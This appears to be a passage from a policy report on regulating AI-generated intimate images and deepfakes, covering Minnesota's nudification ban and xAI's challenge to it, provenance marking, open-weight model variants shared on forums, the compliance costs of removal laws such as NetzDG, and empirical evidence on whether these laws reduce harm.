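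The main restrictions came 16 days after the launch, long before any regulator could finish an investigation. Public outrage, the blocks in Asia and the threat of fines all came at once, so no one can say which of them prompted the company to act. The legal cases have taken much longer. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October. Five children have brought a class action in California over sexual images that they say users made from their photographs, and two Arkansas families and a British member of parliament have also sued. MPR News reports that xAI has also begun suing users it accuses of evading Grok's safeguards.

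### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's legislators responded to the spread of "nudify" tools by banning the tools themselves. Only one legislator voted against the ban, and the governor signed it on May 7, 2026. Three women had told a House committee that a man they knew and trusted had made sexual images of them and of dozens of others, in one case from a family photograph on a private Facebook account. Removal laws do little for such victims as long as the man doesn't share the images.

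The Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology* bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users "nudify" an image or video, or doing it for them. Nudifying means showing an intimate part that the original did not show, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it belongs to the identifiable person depicted. The law also bans advertising such tools. It exempts software that requires the user's own technical or artistic skill, which protects ordinary editing programs.

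The text makes no exception for consent, and the owner can be liable without knowing what a user is doing. The person depicted can sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages, and the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

Penalties this large could lead developers to refuse too many requests, much as some removal laws give hosts a reason to remove too much. Suppose a developer loses $1 of business when it refuses a lawful request and has a 1 percent chance of paying the maximum penalty when it wrongly allows an unlawful one. Each wrongly allowed request then has an expected cost of $5,000, so the developer saves money by refusing any request with more than about a one in 5,000 chance of breaking the law. Those could easily include requests for beach photographs and life drawings.

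xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect. It accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in preventing the spread of fake nudes of real people without their consent, but argues that the law is overbroad, meaning that it prohibits too much protected speech along with the harmful kind. The company objects that the ban covers images without any nudity, punishes developers that already forbid such use, and has no exceptions for consenting adults or for political, artistic or medical work. It considers existing laws, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a less restrictive remedy.

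Minnesota's main reply is that its law regulates a tool, not speech. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) compares Grok's editing feature to lock picks, a comparison taken from a case about breaking copy protection. If the court accepts this argument, the law need only pass intermediate scrutiny, a milder test than the one California's election deepfake law failed. The argument is open to doubt, because a court cannot tell whether a tool has violated the law without looking at what the picture shows.

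The state's answer on consent is that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. It dismisses xAI's preferred remedies as too late because someone must first find the image, and more than half of victims do not know who made it. This argument is persuasive when the maker never posts the image, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty applies only to published images.

The state's argument is weaker on satire. It argues that the realism requirement "fully exempts" parody, but it also suggests that someone who wants a picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman could make it in Photoshop. If parody were fully exempt, that person would not need another tool. The Eighth Circuit refused to suspend Minnesota's election deepfake law and reasoned that Christopher Kohls's video of Kamala Harris fell outside that law because he had labelled it as parody. A Grok user adds any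 such label after the tool has made the picture, so the developer cannot rely on it.

xAI still has to show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The state points out that xAI offers examples of lawful images but no figures for how common they are. The state's figures need care too. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) repeats the estimate of three million images, which describes Grok before the January 14 restrictions. For 2026, xAI's own complaint reports 50,000 suspended accounts and over 70,000 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material. Those numbers would rise with more abuse, but also with more diligent detection.

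The trial judge, Donovan Frank, twice refused to stop the law before the appeal, in July and on September 4. He found that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm, and he did not assess whether the First Amendment claim was likely to succeed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He then refused to suspend the law during the appeal, according to Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (2026). The Eighth Circuit suspended it on October 2. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so a drafter cannot tell which part of the law troubled the judges.

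Minnesota's law had already affected Grok. eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* warns that users in different states could increasingly get different versions of the same service. The state relies on xAI's ability to disable the feature selectively, which makes compliance cheaper than withdrawing Grok altogether. Texas and California have narrower laws aimed at operators of nudification services, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*.

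In May 2026, negotiators for the European Union's Parliament and member states agreed to add AI systems that generate sexual images without consent, or child sexual abuse material, to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. They set December 2, 2026 as the compliance date. The version Parliament adopted in March exempted systems with effective measures to stop users from making such images. This kind of exemption gives a general-purpose developer a reason to invest in filters, whereas under Minnesota's text even a developer with excellent filters is liable for a request that gets through. The drawback is a dispute over what "effective" means, which a regulator could settle by publishing a test.

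### Provenance marks and how they get lost

Developers can mark synthetic media with signed metadata, an invisible watermark or both. Under C2PA, a technical standard backed by companies including Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, the software writes a record of how it made the file, adds a hash of the content and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public certificate can check that nobody has changed the content or the record since.

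An invisible watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. Google's SynthID, for example, makes changes too slight for people to notice, in a pattern that a matching detector can find.

Metadata often disappears by accident. A screenshot is a new file without the old record, and many services strip metadata when they compress uploads. Watermarks survive ordinary compression much better, but heavy editing or processing with another AI model can weaken them. A detector usually recognises only the watermarks it was built for. The first draft of the European Commission's code of practice on marking, from December 2025, therefore asked developers to combine several techniques.

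A missing mark shows very little, since most genuine photographs have none and a forger can choose a tool that adds none. A valid mark can also mislead, because someone who wanted to discredit a genuine video could make a trivial change with an AI editor and point to the resulting mark. Viewers therefore need to know what the tool did to the file, which a bare "made with AI" label does not show.

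### Marking duties and their dates

| Law | What the developer must add | What the host must do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | A machine-readable mark, as far as technically feasible | No specific duty to preserve or display the mark | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market, under the May 2026 agreement |
| India, IT Rules | A clear label, plus permanent metadata where technically feasible | Large networks must ask users about synthetic uploads, check the answers and label | February 20, 2026 |
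| China, labelling measures | A visible or audible label, plus metadata that identifies the service | Check the metadata and add a label | September 1, 2025 |

The December date comes from the same agreement as the nudification ban, and a drafter should confirm both in the published amendment. India also forbids services that offer the tools from letting users remove or suppress the label. The European rule leaves a gap because a host can strip the mark even after a developer has fully complied.

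China's rules connect the duties of AI developers and hosts most closely. If a file's metadata records that AI made it, the host labels it as AI-generated. If the metadata has no such record but the uploader declares that AI made the file, the host labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the host only detects traces of AI, it labels the file as suspected AI-generated content. Viewers can therefore see how strong the evidence is, although the last label still depends on an unreliable classifier.

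### Whether hosts keep and show the marks

Two tests from October 2025 suggest that hosts were then the weakest part of the system. The Washington Post made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches C2PA metadata, and uploaded it to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and only in the description, where few people look. The news site Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled about 30 percent of them.

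The newspaper tested a single video, so its result covers only one format and does not measure how often the platforms fail. Indicator's test is much larger, but its result depends on the tools it chose, since some add marks that a platform can read and others do not. Both tests predate the Indian and European duties, and the platforms may have improved since. A regulator could repeat the tests every month at little cost by uploading marked files and recording what happens to the marks.

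A duty to mark synthetic media needs a matching duty on hosts to keep the mark and show it. California has passed such a law, which is due to require large platforms to disclose provenance data from January 2027. Disclosing this data is far easier than recognising an unmarked fake, because the software only has to read an existing record.

### Open-weight models and small services

Duties of this kind work best against a company with a known address and a product it controls, but much of the supply of synthetic intimate images comes from outside such companies. Ding and colleagues drew on more than a hundred sources to sort the technologies involved into 11 categories, from training datasets and models to app stores, search engines and payment processors. They found that users had turned open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux into tens of thousands of variants designed to make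 these images, mostly of women.

Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, studied how people obtain the tools by analysing 282,154 comments on the anonymous forum 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. They coded samples by hand, then trained software to label the full 4chan collection. The two forums served different users. On 4chan, people shared 156 LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt an image model to imitate a particular person, targeting 141 female celebrities. Private individuals can be targeted too, because a LoRA can work with as few as 20 training pictures and runs on modest hardware.

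Reddit's users were more likely to promote finished products, and the researchers found links to 54 commercial nudification apps there. The researchers chose forums already devoted to such material, so their counts apply only to these communities. They also linked users who teach others to 56.3 percent of the cases in which a newcomer began making images, but this is an association, and some of those newcomers would surely have learned elsewhere.

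Many forum members knew about the laws but were not worried by them. Medeiros and colleagues argue that even laws against generating the images do not deter the people who distribute the tools. Ding and colleagues identify a related drafting problem. Several American states punish whoever "creates" an intimate deepfake without making clear whether that is the person who typed the request, the company that runs the app, or the programmer who adapted the model. Legislators should specify which of these they mean.

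The table shows how far each duty is likely to reach.

| Duty | Large company's own service | Small nudification app | Open-weight model on a user's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse certain outputs | Yes | Only by closing, since these outputs are the product | No, the user can remove the filter |
| Mark outputs | Yes | Rarely, if the operator ignores the law | No, the user can skip the marking step |
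| Withdraw the product | Yes | Yes, if the authorities can reach the operator | No, only new downloads can be stopped |
| Duties on app stores, payment firms and model repositories | Seldom needed | Yes, by cutting off customers and income | Partly, by making new models and add-ons harder to find |

Minnesota's law covers small apps, but an anonymous operator abroad may ignore the ban and the penalty. Its exemption for skilled users may also protect some open-weight tools that are hard to use. A court would have to decide whether installing a model and choosing its settings count as technical skill in shaping the picture. The European marking duty applies to open-source systems, unlike much of the AI Act, but anyone who downloads one can delete the code that adds the mark.

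Companies that supply these services are easier to find than the people who run them. Investigators have identified over 100 nudification apps in Apple's and Google's stores, and the two companies could remove all of them. Civitai, a large repository for image models, banned models of real people in 2025, and Medeiros and colleagues treat its policy as evidence that such bans are feasible and that researchers can measure their effect. The same study found people sharing files through short-lived file-sharing sites and private messaging groups instead. Civitai's ban therefore mainly stops people who would not know where else to look. That may still be a large group, since it includes people like the twelve-year-old, described by a Minnesota witness, who has a classmate's photograph.

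## Estimating the cost of compliance and who bears it

Developers' duties don't cover many of the tools people use to make intimate deepfakes, so hosts will still have to remove much of the material at their own expense. A large network spends mostly on the time moderators take to handle reports. A small host may spend far more on keeping someone available to review reports than on the reviews themselves.

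### What a host pays for

| Cost item | Fixed part | Part that grows |
|---|---|---|
| Intake of reports | Building a form and telling users about it | Very little |
| Human review | Having someone available before the deadline passes | Time per report, multiplied by the number of reports |
| Detection | Installing matching software or connecting to a vendor | Computing and checking matches, as uploads increase |
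| Legal advice | Working out whether and how the law applies | Difficult cases |
| Appeals | Setting up a procedure | Removals that users contest |
| Record keeping | Logging software and a periodic report | Very little |
| Penalties | None | Missed items, and the chance of a fine for each |

Reports rise roughly in line with users, so the costs that rise with reports are similar per user for hosts of any size. A small host's disadvantage comes from the fixed costs, which it spreads over fewer users.

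Penalties are the hardest item to budget for, and they also affect which posts a host removes. The American law firm Reed Smith (2026) notes that the penalties a host could face under the TAKE IT DOWN Act depend on how the FTC counts violations. If each view of an image counted as a separate violation, the total penalty for a major platform could be enormous.

### What NetzDG cost

In May 2017, Germany's governing parties estimated in their bill for NetzDG that networks would spend €28 million a year complying, including €25 million on handling complaints (Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Rechtsdurchsetzung in sozialen Netzwerken*, 2017). Bitkom, the German digital industry association, predicted €530 million. After the law passed, the Federal Statistical Office surveyed companies and put the cost at €20.4 million, according to the federal government's evaluation (Bundesregierung,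 2020).

| Who produced the figure | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bitkom | Before the law | €530 million |
| Governing parties | Before the law | €29 million a year for business, including €1 million for services other than social networks |
| Federal Statistical Office | After the law | €20.4 million a year for business |
| Governing parties | Before the law | About €4 million a year for the federal government |
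| Federal Statistical Office | After the law | €2.2 million a year for the federal government |

Bitkom's forecast was 26 times the measured cost. Part of the difference may be because parliament dropped the bill's requirement that networks remove all copies of an unlawful post. Some of the governing parties' estimates were also far off. They allowed €50,000 for each public report, but the Statistical Office found that a report took about 25 hours of work and cost just under €1,600. They assumed at least 500,000 complaints a year, but the networks counted nearly a million in 2018.

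The Statistical Office attributes the low total to the complaint systems the large networks already had. A host that had to build such a system or match copies would pay more, so €20.4 million is not a sound estimate of what a deepfake mandate would cost.

The breakdown is also puzzling, because about 92 percent of the total is for training and supporting the people who handle complaints, nearly all of it in payments to outside firms. Running the complaint system itself accounts for only €1.6 million, or 4,150 hours a year for each of ten networks, which is the work of two or three people. But Echikson and Knodt report that Facebook had 65 people working on NetzDG complaints in 2018 and Google about 100, in addition to Twitter's 50. If each of those 215 people worked 1,600 hours a year at the Statistical Office's rate of €37.48 an hour, they would cost about €12.9 million.

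The Statistical Office measured only the additional cost of the law, and many of these moderators might have reviewed the same posts without it. Some of their pay may also be included in the payments to outside firms. Headcounts can also be misleading, since Facebook's 65 people received fewer than five complaints each per month and presumably had other work.

Change.org, a small company that runs a petition site, told Echikson and Knodt that complying with the law had cost about €5,000 and taken 30 working days, and that it expected to need only 5 to 10 days in future. Its existing rules already banned everything that German law prohibited. The company's international team gave German complaints priority, sometimes to the detriment of complaints from other countries. No official estimate includes this effect.

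### The fines Germany imposed

By June 30, 2020, the Federal Office of Justice had opened 1,462 proceedings under NetzDG. In 1,353 of them, a user had complained that a network left a post up. The office had dropped 682 cases, some because it found no sign of systemic failure, and issued one fine, which was not yet final.

The Federal Office for Justice fined Facebook €2 million over its transparency report for the first half of 2018 (Drabiniok, 2019, *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*). Facebook's complaint form was hard to find, which mattered because users who missed it used the ordinary reporting button, and networks that left those complaints out of their reports were publishing incomplete figures.

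The Independent's *Germany slaps messaging app Telegram with $5 million fine* (2022) reports that the office fined the messaging service €5.125 million in October 2022. Telegram had not provided a way to report unlawful content or named a representative in Germany. The Bonn District Court later overturned both penalty notices because they named the wrong company. According to heise online's *Wrong recipient*, the office had fined the firm listed in the app stores, but the court found that Telegram Messenger Inc. very probably ran the service. The office could still appeal.

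Because none of these fines was for leaving up a particular post, the office could establish each violation without deciding whether any post was unlawful. That makes such cases much easier to bring. A mandate should also require each service to name the company that operates it, with a penalty that a court can enforce.

### The British estimate and the first reports from hosts

*The Online Safety Act* (2024), from Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, puts the Act's cost at £2.97 billion over ten years, within a range of £2.16 billion to £3.85 billion. The ministry published this estimate, its latest, in October 2024, a year after the Act became law but before the duties on illegal content applied. Additional content moderation accounts for £1.34 billion to £2.5 billion. The total also covers age checks, checks on advertisers and other duties that a deepfake mandate would not need.

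The ministry asked companies how much more they would spend on moderation. For the largest platforms, it used the midpoint of their answers, 7.5 percent of turnover, and tested values from 1 to 15 percent. Companies that expect regulation have a reason to give high estimates. The number of businesses affected is even less certain. The ministry assumed 25,100, but if the number is 139,000, the ten-year cost rises to £12.4 billion. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Online Safety Act 2023 RPC opinion*, an independent review, calls the business figure "indicative" because much depends on later regulations and Ofcom's codes.

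The only evidence from after the duties began is much less precise. Ofcom's *Online Safety Business Survey* (2026) collected answers from staff at 125 services between February and April 2026. Of the services that had made changes because of the Act, about a third reported high or very high costs, and at least a fifth reported low or very low ones. "Very high" meant the cost threatened the organisation's survival. One business had paid $30,000 to $50,000 to connect outside software and was paying $5,000 to $10,000 a month to use it. The sample was not representative, and the most common change was adding age checks, so these answers are weak evidence of what removal alone costs.

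Ofcom also estimates that the Act covers more than 100,000 sites and apps. This is a count of sites rather than businesses, and many of them are foreign, but it is still a reason to take the ministry's higher scenario seriously.

Governments also differ in who pays the regulator. The British estimate includes £539 million in regulatory fees that companies will pay over ten years. German taxpayers paid for enforcing NetzDG, and Germany's bill to implement the Digital Services Act budgeted about €12.8 million a year for the national regulator's staff, materials and overheads. Fees spare taxpayers but add to hosts' costs, so the British government expects to exempt most small companies.

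### Where to set a size threshold

| Law | Threshold | What smaller hosts must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, NetzDG | 2 million registered users in Germany | Name a representative for legal documents |
| EU Digital Services Act | Small companies: fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets. Top tier: 45 million monthly users in the EU | Accept notices and give reasons for removals |
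| UK Online Safety Act | No general exemption; extra duties for designated large services | Meet the illegal-content duties, in proportion to size and risk |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | None | Meet the full 48-hour duty |

A threshold based on user numbers is simple but a poor guide to what a company can afford. Change.org had more than five million users in Germany, well over the threshold, but only 12 employees in Berlin and revenue of about half a million euros. The German threshold was also hard to enforce. The German government reports that networks seldom published user numbers for Germany alone, so the Federal Office of Justice usually had to rely on circumstantial evidence. A law with such a threshold should require hosts to disclose how many users they have in the country.

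The American law avoids this problem by covering hosts of every size. Dupree, Hanlon and Laub (2026), in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now in Full Effect*, point out that the law includes nonprofit organisations and applies to each service separately, so a company that runs a forum as a sideline may be covered. Reed Smith adds that nobody yet knows when a site, such as a resale site, "primarily" provides a forum for users' content. The firm advises any service with a reasonable chance of being covered to comply. Law firms earn money from such advice, and a small host that follows it will pay for a system that the law may not require.

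### Small services that withdraw, and abuse on small sites

Ofcom's researchers also interviewed staff at ten services and heard about two withdrawals. A pornography site with customers in several countries had temporarily closed to British users because it couldn't easily add age checks. Another service had moved its user forum to Facebook because it felt it couldn't afford the extra moderation. Only the second case involves moderation, which is the kind of cost a removal mandate creates. Two cases cannot show how common withdrawals are, and such a survey will miss most services that have closed, because their staff have moved on.

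A removal mandate can strengthen the platforms it was meant to restrain. If a forum moves to Facebook in response, its users lose an independent space and Facebook gains their traffic.

The British government still decided not to exempt small hosts. Its main evidence comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to get child sexual abuse images taken down. Small and medium-sized sites, including file-sharing and image-hosting services, host 87 percent of the content the foundation removes. The government also cites evidence that supporters of the Islamic State group used large platforms to post links to smaller ones, where moderation was weaker. Users can switch sites quickly, so exempt sites could attract the people the law is meant to stop.

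This is a good argument against a blanket exemption, but it does not show that most small sites host abuse. A few negligent image hosts, rather than thousands of hobby forums, could account for nearly all of the 87 percent. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's definition suggests a better test, since it separately covers services that regularly publish intimate images without consent. A legislature could give small hosts lighter duties unless they regularly host prohibited material or ignore complaints.

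### A budget for two hosts

Suppose a forum has 50,000 users, a network has 50 million, and each receives one report a month for every 1,000 users. The network would receive 50,000 reports a month, close to the 44,000 a month that Twitter received in Germany in early 2018. Assume also that a review takes 12 minutes, about the time that Twitter's staffing allowed, and that labour costs €40 an hour at any time of day.

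With a 48-hour deadline, someone at the forum has to check for reports every day, including weekends. Checking for half an hour a day adds 15 hours a month to the 10 hours of reviewing. The network already has enough work for about 14 people at any hour, so the deadline adds almost no work there.

With a three-hour deadline, the forum needs someone on duty for all 720 hours of a 30-day month. The network needs spare staff for busy periods, budgeted at 25 percent.

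| | Forum, 50,000 users | Network, 50 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per month | 50 | 50,000 |
| Review time per month | 10 hours | 10,000 hours |
| **48-hour deadline:** paid hours per month | 25 | 10,000 |
| Cost per month | €1,000 | €400,000 |
| Cost per user per year | €0.24 | €0.10 |
| **Three-hour deadline:** paid hours per month | 720 | 12,500 |
| Cost per month | €28,800 | €500,000 |
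| Cost per user per year | €6.91 | €0.12 |

The shorter deadline raises the network's cost by a quarter and multiplies the forum's by nearly 29. The forum then pays about 58 times as much per user as the network. Its annual bill of €345,600 would have used up more than two-thirds of Change.org's 2017 revenue.

Changing the number of reports or the time per review hardly affects this result, because the forum's moderator spends almost 99 percent of the shift waiting. Paying someone €10 an hour to be on call at home would reduce the forum's cost to €7,500 a month, or €1.80 per user per year, which is still 15 times the network's. Volunteers would cost nothing, but few hobby forums have enough of them to cover every night.

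The budget leaves out software, and adding it would widen the gap in cost per user. Matching software would cost the forum another $1.20 per user per year at $5,000 a month, the low end of what the business in Ofcom's survey pays. The network would pay a fraction of a cent per user even if its bill were several times larger.

A host that only has to obey official notices, as under India's three-hour limit, has less to review but still needs someone on duty at all hours to receive them. A forum that gets one notice a year would need the same hours of staffing as one that gets fifty a month.

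A legislature can protect people quickly without imposing this cost. If the forum's software automatically hides reported intimate images, a moderator can review them the next day. Small hosts could share a duty desk for official orders. Fifty forums of this size would each pay €576 a month to keep one person on duty at all times, and their reviews would fill about 500 of the month's 720 hours. For disputed political recordings, a small host needs a deadline it can meet during the day.

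## Measuring whether the law reduces harm

A legislature that makes hosts pay for review staff and matching software should find out what the money achieves. The number of items removed is a poor guide, though hosts and ministers will usually cite it because hosts already have it. Removals rise when people post more abuse, when more victims complain or when moderators become careless, and they fall if a law stops people from posting abuse. Meta's 5.44 million restrictions in India show how much its software blocked, but not whether anyone there was better off.

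### What to count instead of removals

A deepfake does more harm the more people see it, and compliance with a removal deadline may not show how many did. Suppose a fake video of a candidate gets 100,000 views, 80,000 of them on the first day. A host that removes it after 47 hours complies fully with a 48-hour rule, even though at least four-fifths of the views have already occurred. A regulator would notice this problem by counting views before removal, but not by counting only removals.

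For political deepfakes, an evaluator also has to measure whether viewers believed them. For intimate images, the evaluator should check whether the image reappears and how it has affected the victim's life.

| Outcome | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Views of each item before removal, from the host's logs | Only the host has the logs |
| Belief | Surveys that show the item, with or without a correction, to randomly chosen people | People may answer differently outside a survey |
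| Repeat posting | Share of removed items that reappear within, say, 90 days, on any site | Misses heavily altered copies and private groups |
| Harm to victims | Repeated interviews about safety, work, health and time spent on removal | Misses victims who do not know about the image or avoid researchers |

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Any of these measures can improve for reasons unrelated to the law, so an evaluator also has to estimate what would have happened without it. Economists often use one of two methods.

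Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that the law affects with the change in a similar group that it does not. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, the difference between the two changes is the law's effect.

A synthetic control helps when the law affects only one country or website and no single comparison is close enough. The researcher takes a weighted average of several unaffected countries or sites, choosing the weights so that the average closely matches the affected one before the law. After the law takes effect, the average serves as an estimate of what would have happened without it. To see whether a gap between the two could be due to chance, the researcher repeats this for each unaffected country or site, pretending that the law had applied there. If the real case shows the sharpest break among 20 cases, including itself, the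 p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

Both methods give wrong estimates if something else happens to the affected group at the same time as the law, or if the law changes behaviour in the comparison group, for example because users move there.

### Hateful tweets after NetzDG

The best causal evidence on a removal law comes from Germany's NetzDG. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) compared Twitter followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) with those of Austria's far-right Freedom Party. Both groups wrote in German, but only the users in Germany came under the law. The sample had 1,337 users, about 600 of them in Germany, and some 160,000 tweets about migration and religion from July 2016 to June 2019.

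Software from Google scored each tweet between 0 and 1 on several kinds of hostility. For "toxicity", roughly the rudeness that makes people leave a discussion, the averages were:

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in Germany | 0.45 | 0.42 | −0.03 |
| Comparison users | 0.40 | 0.43 | +0.03 |

The simple difference-in-differences is −0.03 − 0.03 = −0.06. But some people tweeted only before the law or only after it. When Andres and Slivko compared each user's tweets with that user's earlier ones, and adjusted for the date and the age of the account, the effect shrank to −0.02, or about 5 percent of the average score. Attacks on people's identity fell by 0.03, while threats did not change measurably. Users in Germany also posted about 10 percent fewer hateful tweets, although several of the estimates behind that figure are only borderline significant.

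Some checks support the result. The researchers found no effect when they pretended that the law had started a year earlier, or when they looked at tweets about other subjects. The comparison group is the weaker part of the design. Half of the raw difference comes from the comparison users becoming more hostile. The Freedom Party joined Austria's government in December 2017, two weeks before the German duties began, which could have changed how its followers wrote about migrants. But the most hostile Austrian users also became milder towards the end of the period. If that was a side effect of the German law, the estimate is too low.

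Andres and Slivko collected the tweets in May 2020, so they saw only those still online and could not tell whether Twitter had deleted the worst tweets or users had toned down their own. They think it more likely that users toned down their tweets, because most of the change was among moderately hostile tweets and the number of extreme ones hardly changed. A critic of the law might find that worrying, since moderately hostile tweets are usually lawful. Without the deleted tweets, nobody can say how much of the effect was overremoval or self-censorship.

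In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) avoided the Austrian problem by comparing users within Germany. They collected tweets from 2016 to 2019 containing the German word for "refugee" and scored their toxicity with the same software. Among the quarter of users who had been most toxic before the law, toxicity fell by 19 percent relative to other users. Among AfD followers, it fell by about 5 percent.

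The 19 percent estimate is probably too high. Some users ranked in the most toxic quarter because they happened to write several angry tweets in the months before the law, and their later tweets would have been milder on average even without it. A flat trend before the law does not rule this out, because the researchers ranked users on their tweets from that whole period. The AfD comparison avoids this problem because it selects users by the party they follow. Its estimate of 5 percent is also close to the Austrian comparison's result, which makes a small effect fairly credible.

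The law does not seem to have driven people away from the large networks. Jiménez Durán and colleagues estimate that it raised the number of people using Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube in Germany by about 8 percent. They compared German use of these networks with use of the same services in other countries and with use of Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia. The figure is only a rough guide because those last three are so different from social networks.

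### Hate crime after NetzDG

A fall in rude tweets matters more if fewer people get hurt, so Jiménez Durán and colleagues examined 10,080 recorded incidents against refugees, most of them attacks on property. They reasoned that if online hate contributed to these incidents, the law should have had the most effect in towns where many people used the AfD's Facebook page. They worked out where 34,389 of the page's users lived and compared incidents across towns before and after the law.

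After the law, towns had about 1 percent fewer incidents for each additional standard deviation of AfD users per head. This small effect is a difference between more and less exposed towns. It does not show how far the law reduced attacks across Germany, because the method excludes any change that all towns shared.

Attacks were falling anyway as the refugee crisis receded. They did not fall faster where more people voted for the AfD, which is evidence against the explanation that the most hostile towns simply calmed down. The law's effect was about twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, which suggests that it made it harder for attackers to organise. That finding rests on only the 9 percent of incidents for which records showed how many people took part.

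The researchers also used a large household survey that asked the same Germans about refugees in 2016 and 2018. Regular social media users did not become more favourable towards refugees than others. If the law reduced violence, it seems to have done so without changing people's attitudes towards refugees.

To estimate the national effect, the researchers compared Germany with a "synthetic Germany", a weighted mixture of 21 other countries. From 2018 to 2020, the real Germany had about 0.03 fewer hate crimes per 10,000 people a year than the synthetic one (p = 0.045), or some 250 fewer a year in a population of about 83 million. Lithuania makes up 55 percent of the mixture, which looks odd, but the result holds without it. As a check, the researchers ran the same test on homicides, which the law should not have affected, and found no effect.

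The researchers used violent offences as their indicator instead of Germany's official hate-crime count. The official count includes online offences, which a law like NetzDG can push up simply by making people report more.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues warn against reading their results as blanket support for moderation, since they could not measure all its downsides. Germany fell from third place in 2016 to seventeenth in 2020 in an expert index of freedom of expression, and the researchers do not know whether the law contributed. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, are more confident, but they recommend basing moderation on existing laws and keeping the rules clear and narrow.

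All of this evidence concerns hate, and neither research team tested whether Germans saw or believed fewer false claims. The effect on violence probably does not carry over to deepfakes. If the law reduced violence by disrupting groups that organised attacks, there is no obvious equivalent group to disrupt when one man makes an intimate image of a colleague. The German studies do make it likely that a removal duty backed by fines can change what people post on a large network, at least slightly.

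### What is known about false-news laws

There is much less evidence on false-news laws themselves. Helm and Nasu (2021), in *Regulatory Responses to ‘Fake News’ and Freedom of Expression*, asked whether correction, removal and criminal penalties are likely to work, but had to rely mostly on psychology experiments.

Helm and Nasu expect little from corrections. People tend to accept claims that fit their beliefs and resist corrections that don't. A 2017 review of many experiments found that corrections did not reliably eliminate a false belief, especially among people who had come up with their own arguments for it. Corrections sometimes strengthened the belief, although Helm and Nasu accept that this is rare. But a correction that persuades only a third of readers may still be worth having.

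Helm and Nasu describe Singapore's correction orders, but the experiments they rely on did not test those orders. Corrections ordered by a minister differ from those in experiments in at least two ways. Users may scroll past a notice, whereas participants in an experiment are shown the correction directly. Depending on their politics, users may also trust a minister more or less than a researcher.

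Testing whether the orders work would be hard but possible. Ministers tend to issue them when a post is already spreading, and most posts fade within days regardless. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore make an order appear to cause a decline that would have happened anyway. A researcher would need to compare posts that received an order with similar false posts that did not, using hourly counts of how often people shared each.

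Helm and Nasu think removal is no better. Many people will have seen a false story before it comes down, and removing it gives them nothing to believe in its place. Some will treat the removal as proof that the story was true, and the attention can spread it further. These worries are reasonable for a political deepfake but hardly apply to an intimate image, which is removed to stop people from looking at it, not to change their minds.

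The paper favours criminal penalties because a deterred author never publishes the falsehood at all. Yet it acknowledges that no specific empirical study had shown that such penalties deter people from creating or spreading false news. It relies instead on the general theory that punishment prevents crime, and concedes that the penalties will not reach authors in countries where the act is legal. It would limit the offence to serious harm and let defendants prove that a claim was true. Even so, the recommendation rests on very little evidence, and governments have used such offences to jail journalists.

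The review dates from early 2021, so it doesn't cover later research on corrections or current synthetic media. A drafter can fairly cite it to say that nobody had shown by then that punishing false news reduced it, but not as proof that such laws fail.

### Three forums after the House vote

At least one study has tried to measure how people responded to a law on intimate deepfakes. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) studied three forums from November 2024 to September 2025. One was 4chan, and they call the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

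In the middle of that period, on April 28, 2025, the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it almost certain that the president would sign it. On May 5, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after a service provider withdrew. The researchers could not separate the effects of the two events, so they treated them as a single event.

Each forum has many sections for different kinds of pornography. For each section where people share or request synthetic images, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro built a synthetic control from other sections of the same site. If fear of the law had suppressed deepfakes, posting in those sections should have fallen below the control. In most of them, it rose above the control.

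| Section | Average weekly posts, compared with the synthetic control | Rank by sharpness of the break | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

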